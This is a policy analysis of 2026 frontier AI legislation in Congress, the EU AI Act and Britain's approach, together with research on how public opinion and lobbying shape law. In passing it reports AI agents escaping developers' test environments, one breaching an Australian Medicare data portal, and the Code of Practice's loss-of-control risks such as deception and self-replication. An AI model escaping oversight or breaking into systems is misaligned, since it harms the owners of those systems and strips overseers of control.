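In March 2026, the White House was still asking Congress to override state laws that imposed "undue burdens" on AI, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The next month, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) dates a shift in the policy debate to that announcement. He says it was most noticeable among senior Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. At the start of June, Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

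A few days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members from each party released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks covering the risk that a model used inside the company might get around human oversight. Developers that broke the safety rules would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also included incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

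In return, states would have lost the power to regulate AI model development for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that it would turn a floor for state law into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control but opposed it for the same reason. Chip Roy, a very conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

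Charlie Bullock similarly thought that the draft was the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but that its preemption clause made it worse than no law.

### How lawmakers used the incidents

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. An advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a sponsor of the bill, said this was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by Trahan's office. Another sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called the situation a "four-alarm fire".

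By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

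On 16 September, a coalition of American advocates wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts demanded a strong response. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. They gave distrust as one reason, writing that AI companies had "broken the public trust time and again". The signatories included groups that work on catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute, and others better known for work on children, families or consumers, such as Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and Consumer Reports.

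This is roughly the coalition we would expect if the political-support argument is right. A children's group that distrusts AI companies because of chatbots has a reason to back outside audits of frontier models, even without expertise in loss of control. The letter mentioned chatbot rules for children only as one of several other measures that deserved attention.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of another bill in November. In the announcement, Jacobs complained that companies were regulating themselves even as their models escaped from tests and broke into other firms' computers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). None of the three mentioned the Australian breach there. A break-in at another company is a useful example for politicians because it makes loss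 of control sound like an ordinary crime with an ordinary victim. But it is much less moving than the death of a child, and nobody could testify to Congress as Megan Garcia had about her son.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, groups developers by size. To fall into any group, a developer must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses.

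- Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it had done so.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures were good enough.

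The spending test would cover a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold very little. Such a company would be exempt from most of the duties in California's SB 53, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Two other provisions go further than SB 53. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which California leaves to the companies. Developers would also have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, while California requires this only if the loss of control kills or injures someone. A harmless escape would probably have to be reported, but the bill does not define loss of control, so a company might argue that a brief escape from a test did not qualify.

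The licensed organisations would address a weakness in the Illinois audits, which a company can pass by following a poor plan. They would inspect each very large developer at least every six months, including its internal use of models. If they found a problem, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the inspectors would have another week to say whether that was enough. The bill does not directly require the developer to make the recommended repairs, although it tells officials to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. It also protects the inspectors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which gives them less reason to be strict.

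Inspectors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), included the same test. Suppose a hypothetical model has expected benefits of $300 billion but could cause a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes, but if the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $1 trillion and it fails. Inspectors would have little data to help them choose between those probabilities.

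Supporters of the democratic argument might object to the test itself. People who bear a risk may not accept it just because someone else's gains are larger, and the bill leaves that judgement to private inspectors the developer hires.

### The power to suspend a model

The most forceful part of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk almost as SB 53 does, with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

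Inspectors who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. In an urgent case the Secretary could do so without warning the company. The company could then ask for a hearing and would get a decision within 30 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed. Courts could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. A developer that ignored a final order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

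Alignment researchers who doubt that people could always switch off a misbehaving system would probably welcome the power to block its release. But the "imminent" standard is difficult to apply to this kind of danger. Inspectors might find that a model had learned to deceive its developer, yet be unable to predict what it would do or when.

The bill would also limit the government. No official, including the president, could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. That would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would also make a great deal depend on one cabinet member's judgement. Officials could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the rules to smaller models if those became dangerous.

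### From a three-year block to a federal floor

Preemption changed more than any other part of the proposals. The sponsors spent seven weeks rewriting the June draft after groups such as Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy organisation, opposed it. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing duties on developers in only three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still have regulated children's chatbots, privacy and their own use of AI. Public Knowledge then endorsed the bill, according to another release from Trahan's office, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*.

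The July bill was a mixed improvement for anyone worried about catastrophe. Its clause covered fewer subjects than the June version, but it applied directly to the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and no longer expired after three years. The clause would also have taken effect at once, while large developers would have had a year to publish their frameworks. One expert quoted by Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional statements, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. The bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections but would have left states free to keep theirs.

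In September, Cruz was negotiating a Senate bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would have given developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could have challenged its decisions in court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Stan (2026), relaying Reuters reporting in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week, but by early December it was not among the leading proposals.

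AI companies were also writing legislation. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale set by SB 53, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that evaluators, whom developers could have paid, would have registered with the Commerce Department, and that the draft would have preempted some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. Anthropic called the policies sensible and said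 it had been advocating them openly since June.

Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer took a different approach to state law in their SAFE AI Act. In her office's announcement on 19 November, Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Utah Republican, said the bill left room for her state to set its own safeguards. Trahan announced revisions to the FRONTIER Act the same day. In the first week of December, Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released a full draft of their bill, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

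Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call these the three serious frontier bills in Congress and note that none would preempt stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Outside checks | Enforcement | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Independent verification organisations | Penalties of up to $1 million a day | Overridden on model development for three years |
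| FRONTIER Act, July | Yearly audits, and licensed inspectors for the largest developers | Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Senate draft, September | Still in dispute | Government could block certain unsafe models | Overridden |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Registered evaluators | Government could block a model only for listed, imminent risks | Some overridden |
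| SAFE AI Act, November | Outside evaluation | Civil penalties and emergency power to stop a model | Stronger laws kept |
| FRONTIER Act, revised November | Evaluation under a Commerce regulator | Government could block dangerous models | Stronger laws kept |
| MONITOR Act, December | Evaluation under a Commerce regulator | Approval needed before release | Stronger laws kept |

Incident reporting changed much less. The June draft, the July bill and the SAFE AI Act outline all included it, and three states already required it.

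### Did the incidents and the polls cause the change?

The sponsors released the June draft before most of the incidents became public. The text of the FRONTIER Act is dated 22 July and its emergency power fills about 16 pages, so an escape in the same week can hardly explain that power. Experts' advice, the Mythos announcement and the state laws the sponsors wanted to replace better explain the early drafts.

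Voters were also not demanding these bills when their sponsors wrote them. In Navigator Research's polls, AI was still a low priority in August 2026 but had risen steeply by October. The decision to keep stronger state laws and the proposal to license models both came after that rise, so public pressure could have contributed to them. But they also came after the November elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027. Democrats who expected to have more power in a few weeks had less reason to give up state laws in exchange for Republican votes.

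The sequence fits Kingdon's account of policy windows fairly well. Specialists and a few legislators had detailed proposals ready, and the incidents drew attention to them. Distrust seems to have made concessions to the companies harder to defend, since a sponsor who let developers set their own rules would have had to justify that choice just after the developers' models had escaped.

One event in the Senate supports the misdirection argument more directly than anything in the states' records. Before the August recess, Cruz cancelled a committee markup that would have dealt with AI, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. A busy committee might face a similar choice between a chatbot bill and a frontier bill. But Cruz's stated reason may not have been his real one, and he was still negotiating over preemption and the government's powers. By September he was saying the committee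 might hold a markup after all.

### The bills after the elections

House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee that month (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of August, Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on fake intimate images.

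Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then choose the committee chairs, so Cruz will no longer decide what the Senate Commerce Committee takes up. In October, the committee's senior Democrat published her own plan for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed the same day to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats will still need Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Bills with Republican sponsors, such as the SAFE AI Act, therefore have a better chance than the MONITOR Act unless Schiff finds Republican support.

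The White House has begun to impose some of the same duties without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and that Schiff's licensing plan would in effect formalise how the administration already handles model releases. The administration can relax these demands at any time, which it could not do if they were set by statute. But companies that have already hired auditors and waited for permission to release a model will find it harder to argue that a law requiring both is impossible to follow.

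## Europe and Britain compared

The European Union has had binding rules for the most capable AI models since August 2025. Britain still has none, although the government elected in 2024 promised some and surveys show strong public support for them. People in both places seem similarly worried about AI, so distrust alone cannot explain why their laws differ so much.

The evidence on worry about AI is patchy. Eurobarometer, the EU's official opinion survey, found in 2024 that 84% of people in the EU thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency, but it did not cover Britain. The Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries in 2025 and found that about four in ten British adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with about three in ten in Germany and about half in Italy. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey later that year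 found strong support for regulation in both Britain and Germany.

### How a product safety law came to cover frontier models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people had used a modern chatbot. It based the Act largely on product safety law. A toy maker must check a toy against safety requirements before selling it in the EU, and the Commission wanted similar checks on AI systems it called "high-risk". These included AI in products such as medical devices, and AI that could affect people's fundamental rights, for example in hiring, lending and policing. The proposal also banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments.

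This approach works best when a product's purpose is known. Software that ranks job applications has one purpose, so its maker can test whether it treats women fairly. A general-purpose model can rank applications, write code and discuss chemistry, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. The 2021 proposal had no rules for such models.

The Future of Life Institute soon began pressing the EU to close this gap. EU governments had drafted a partial solution by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they left the Commission to decide the duties later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, when it voted to make developers of these models identify and reduce foreseeable risks.

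People who usually disagreed about AI risk supported EU rules for general-purpose AI models. Timnit Gebru, who had criticised the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in AI training, signed a statement in April 2023 against exempting these models from the EU's AI Act. Small European technology firms also wanted the law to regulate the big developers, because they feared being held responsible for models they had not built.

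OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules, arguing that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising national developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies lobbied against the rules. Negotiators compromised in December by putting binding duties in the Act and using a code of practice to explain how developers could meet them.

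### Thresholds, fines and the Code of Practice

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips that each completed 400 trillion operations a second would reach this threshold in about 29 days, and the American frontier safety laws' threshold of 10^26 in about 290 days. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers capable enough, which partly answers Governor Newsom's complaint that size is a poor guide to danger.

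Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

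The Act is vague about which systemic risks developers have to consider, but the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting and took comments from about a thousand participants. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

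The Code names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible sources. Signatories must tell regulators within five days if a model copies itself out of their systems. Under California's SB 53, a developer might not have to report this if nobody was hurt.

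These four risks are much closer to what AI risk specialists worry about than to anything most voters had experienced by 2025. An early draft had also listed large-scale discrimination, and rights groups objected when the drafters made it optional. Under the misdirection argument, familiar harms should push out unfamiliar ones, which is the opposite of what happened here. But experts wrote the Code after legislators had finished the Act, so public fear had little chance to influence the list.

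This might trouble someone who accepts the democratic argument. The Code also lets each developer propose the level of risk it considers acceptable, subject to the Commission's scrutiny.

### A ban for one harm and a delay for others

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. For AI, its main purpose was to postpone the duties on high-risk systems, because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed. Weeks later, people on the social network X began using its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The European Parliament and national governments then added a ban on "nudification" apps to the AI part of the package.

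The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed those duties to December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The nudification ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, has applied since 2 December 2026.

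The same legislators, amending the same law in the same year, acted quickly against fake nudes, which have identifiable victims, but gave companies more time to prevent the more diffuse harm of discriminatory hiring software. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online knows that someone has harmed her, while one rejected by hiring software may never learn that no person read her application. Even if she suspects discrimination, she would need data on hundreds of other applicants to show it.

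This is better evidence that visibility matters than a comparison of two countries would be. It is not conclusive, because the remedies also differed in cost. A ban on nudification apps costs respectable companies almost nothing, while the high-risk duties would have imposed costs on thousands of banks, employers and software firms.

The Omnibus gives less support to the claim that visible harms crowd out catastrophic ones. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay to the duties on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The duties on general-purpose models began the next month anyway, and the Commission did not propose postponing them in the Omnibus. Job applicants and borrowers lost most from the amendment, and their problems are neither dramatic nor catastrophic.

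### What British people want

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research institutes, surveyed 3,513 people in the UK. 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022–23 (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm.

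Two-thirds of respondents said they had encountered harm from AI at least a few times, most often false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) or deepfakes (58%). Half felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values.

In *Great (public) expectations*, Imogen Parker (2025), an associate director at the institute, describes a follow-up survey of 1,928 adults in late 2025. Of those surveyed, 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. Just over half (51%) did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, and 84% were concerned that the government would put the industry's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI.

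These surveys probably overstate how much people would demand from politicians. People readily agree that products should be safe, but neither survey's main findings show how they would rank an AI law against shorter hospital waiting lists. The Ada Lovelace Institute also campaigns for regulation. But even if the true figures were 20 points lower, most people would still want a regulator able to stop a dangerous product.

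### What happened to the British bill

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, which set out its legislative plans, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as BusinessCloud reported. It did not announce a bill.

By December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill", preferring to regulate specific areas. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the May 2026 King's Speech again contained no dedicated AI bill, though it did propose letting companies test AI products under controlled conditions. Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer and gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a place at Cabinet meetings.

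Narayan was no keener on a bill. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he said at the Labour Party conference in September that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer interviewed for the article said Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who copies work without permission usually risks a lawsuit from the work's owners. A ban on training in Britain would also do little to protect the country from models trained abroad, which are the ones British people use.

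Two parliamentary committees wanted much more. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report's evidence concerned present harms, such as sexual deepfakes, biased profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason.

In November another committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, relied more on recent cases of AI agents escaping tests and entering government systems. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps, including a lack of mandatory incident reports and of powers to halt a model's use. It noted that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, depends on companies'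 voluntary cooperation. The two committees worried about different dangers, but both wanted Parliament to put duties on developers.

On 30 November Burnham told MPs the institute had warned him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He proposed four principles covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and using AI for good. But he wanted G20 countries to agree on common principles before Britain passed another law of its own. The target for that agreement is November 2027, and the government has no timetable for an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

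Britain may still get some frontier rules sooner through a cybersecurity bill. In October the government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly meant to protect essential services from cyberattacks. Smith (2026) says in a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise those that refuse. If an electricity company relied on an AI model, for instance, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The Commons was considering Lords amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Burnham accepted that the bill would not deal fully with AI's wider dangers.

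| | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Fake intimate images | Ban on nudification apps since December 2026 | A 2025 law against creating such images of adults without consent |
| AI in hiring and lending | Specific duties from December 2027 | General equality, data protection and consumer law |
| Frontier models | Binding duties on safety tests, risk reduction and incident reports | Voluntary testing, with a cybersecurity clause before Parliament |
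| Power to withdraw a dangerous model | Held by the Commission | No general power |

### The fear of losing access

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI, including a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He said the government understood the public demand for action on AI safety (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*), but he worried that American developers might respond to a British law by keeping their best models out of the country. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

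Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited by Smith, gives some evidence of how much a law might reduce access to AI models. It found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. EU privacy and competition laws probably caused part of the difference between Britain and the EU, but even if the AI Act caused all of it, the Act would have affected only about four releases in every hundred.

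Reynolds could reply that one missing model matters a great deal if it is the best at finding security flaws. A developer might also be more willing to give up Britain's market of about 70 million people than the EU's of about 450 million. The research also does not cover the early access that companies voluntarily give the institute. Still, Britain already lacks some models even though it has no AI law, and British voters seem more willing than their ministers to accept a delay. Parker's survey did not ask whether voters would give up the best models altogether.

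### Why two cases cannot settle the matter

The comparison at least shows that widespread worry is not enough to produce a frontier safety law, since Britain has had plenty of worry without passing one. The EU also didn't need a public outcry to start legislating, because the Commission wrote its proposal before AI was an important issue for most voters.

Several differences between the EU and Britain could explain their different results, and two cases are too few to show which ones mattered. The EU was already debating a suitable bill when ChatGPT appeared, so supporters of frontier rules only had to amend it. Britain had no such bill in 2022, and when AI incidents alarmed ministers in 2026, they turned to a cybersecurity bill already in Parliament. This fits Kingdon's view that a proposal needs to be ready when an issue gets attention. But the EU also has a larger market and a civil service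 whose main job is to propose common rules, while Britain has had three prime ministers since ChatGPT's release, and its institute depends on the goodwill of American companies.

Italy and Germany give another reason to doubt that public worry determines a government's position. Italians were among the most worried people in Pew's survey and Germans among the less worried, yet both governments opposed binding duties on general-purpose models in 2023. The survey came two years later, so Italian opinion may have been different at the time.

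EU law also affects Britain. A developer that sells the same model in London and Paris has to assess the model's risks under EU law, and British users benefit from any resulting improvement without Parliament doing anything. This gives British ministers less reason to pass a law, however much the public distrusts AI companies.

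## Whether public opinion or organised pressure decided the outcomes

The misdirection and political-support arguments both assume that public opinion changes what legislatures do. The democratic argument is only that it should, but this would matter little in practice if legislators ignored voters. The assumption is open to doubt. British voters want regulation, but the country has no frontier safety law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 although most polls found that Californians supported it. Companies, advocacy groups, experts and the White House also wanted particular results, and some of them had a great deal of money.

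### What political scientists have found

The best-known evidence that voters have little influence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people on middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population, whose views they used as a proxy for those of economic elites. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

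Taken separately, support from each of the three made a change more likely. To find out which mattered when they disagreed, Gilens and Page put all three into one equation, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

Chance of adoption = constant + 0.03 × average citizens + 0.76 × affluent citizens + 0.56 × interest groups

Going from the lowest to the highest support among affluent citizens raised a proposal's chance of adoption by 76 percentage points. The same change among average citizens raised it by 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most proposals failed regardless of who supported them. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time, so the failure of a popular AI bill needs no special explanation.

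The interest-group measure compares the number of groups on each side:

Alignment = ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups against + 1)

A group with only a mild preference counts as half a group. If five groups oppose an AI bill and none supports it, the score is −1.8. If two other groups then support it, the score rises to −0.7, which removes more than half of the opponents' advantage. This matters for AI because the companies have often disagreed. Anthropic supported SB 53 in California, and OpenAI supported SB 315 in Illinois.

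Critics of the study point out that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that even where the two groups differ in how strongly they support policies, both tend to favour the same policies over others, so a government that follows one group will mostly follow the other.

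Gilens and Page replied that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no influence of their own. That is true, but when two groups agree nine times out of ten, their effects are hard to separate statistically. All three factors together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so much of the rest could come from things the study did not measure, such as who is governor.

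Other research suggests that whether public opinion or organised pressure prevails depends on salience, or how much attention the public pays to an issue. Paul Burstein's 2003 review of earlier studies concluded that opinion usually affects policy, and more so on salient issues. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared opinion with law on 39 state policies and found that law matched majority opinion only about half the time. Salience was among the strongest influences on whether it did. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that companies usually win on technical subjects that few voters follow, because politicians rely on the companies' expertise and face little public scrutiny.

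If this research applies to AI, public opinion is likely to matter most on subjects that voters can follow, such as data centres and children's chatbots. Organised groups are likely to have more influence over whether a frontier AI law requires an outside audit and how large a fine it allows.

### Two wordings, two majorities

Polls on SB 1047 show that it can be hard even to establish what the public wants. In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found that Californians favoured the bill by 59% to 20%. A month later, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that likely voters opposed it by 46% to 28%. The American Prospect attributes the second poll to the Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill.

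The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, then wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. The results appear in the institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*.

| | July: advocates' poll | August: business poll | September: joint poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| What respondents read about the bill | It would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions | It would create an agency to determine how AI models can be developed, and small start-ups could pay tens of millions of dollars in fines | It would require safety protocols, audits and certification, create a state board and let the attorney general sue |
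| Case in favour | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Case against | Red tape would harm innovation and small developers and push companies out of California | Companies might leave, taking investment and jobs | The bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
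| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

The difference in wording almost certainly explains the gap. Opinion did not swing back and forth over the summer, because the institute found 65% support in early August, around the time of the business poll. The type of respondent does not explain the gap either, since the business poll and the joint poll both surveyed about 1,000 likely voters online.

The business poll gave respondents no reason to support the bill and never mentioned safety tests or catastrophic harm. Its line about small start-ups was also misleading, because the bill covered only very expensive models. Its description of a new agency was more accurate, since the bill still proposed one at the time, and Senator Scott Wiener dropped it a few days after the survey. Wiener called the question the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen.

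The joint poll is the best guide, but it shows that support was soft. The bill led by 37 points on the first question, by 26 after respondents read more of each side's arguments, and by 15 when they saw lists of well-known supporters and opponents. A well-funded campaign against the bill might have reduced support further.

In the July poll, 47% of respondents said it would make no difference to them if their state representative supported SB 1047, and 38% were unsure how legislators should vote on it. A governor who read these figures could conclude that a veto would slightly annoy many people but do him little political harm. Public support for the bill was real, but it gave Newsom no strong reason to sign.

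### What the campaign money bought

Lobbying totals give only a rough idea of organised pressure. In 2024, the year of SB 1047, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying, nearly seven times as much as in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Meta reported more than $24 million, but that included lobbying on other issues, such as advertising and children's safety. Companies do not have to disclose how much they spent on each bill or which side they took, so these filings cannot be used to total the spending for and against AI regulation.

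Campaign spending is easier to trace. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Larger figures usually include spending by the cryptocurrency industry. For example, the $250 million reported in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) includes $170 million of crypto money.

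The AI money came mainly from two rival networks, so some of the organised pressure was for stronger regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another main donor. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by late June the side that favoured more regulation had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million for the other side.

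The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Estimates of the spending supporting him range from about $15 million to $19 million, probably because some include more groups. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Lasher had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

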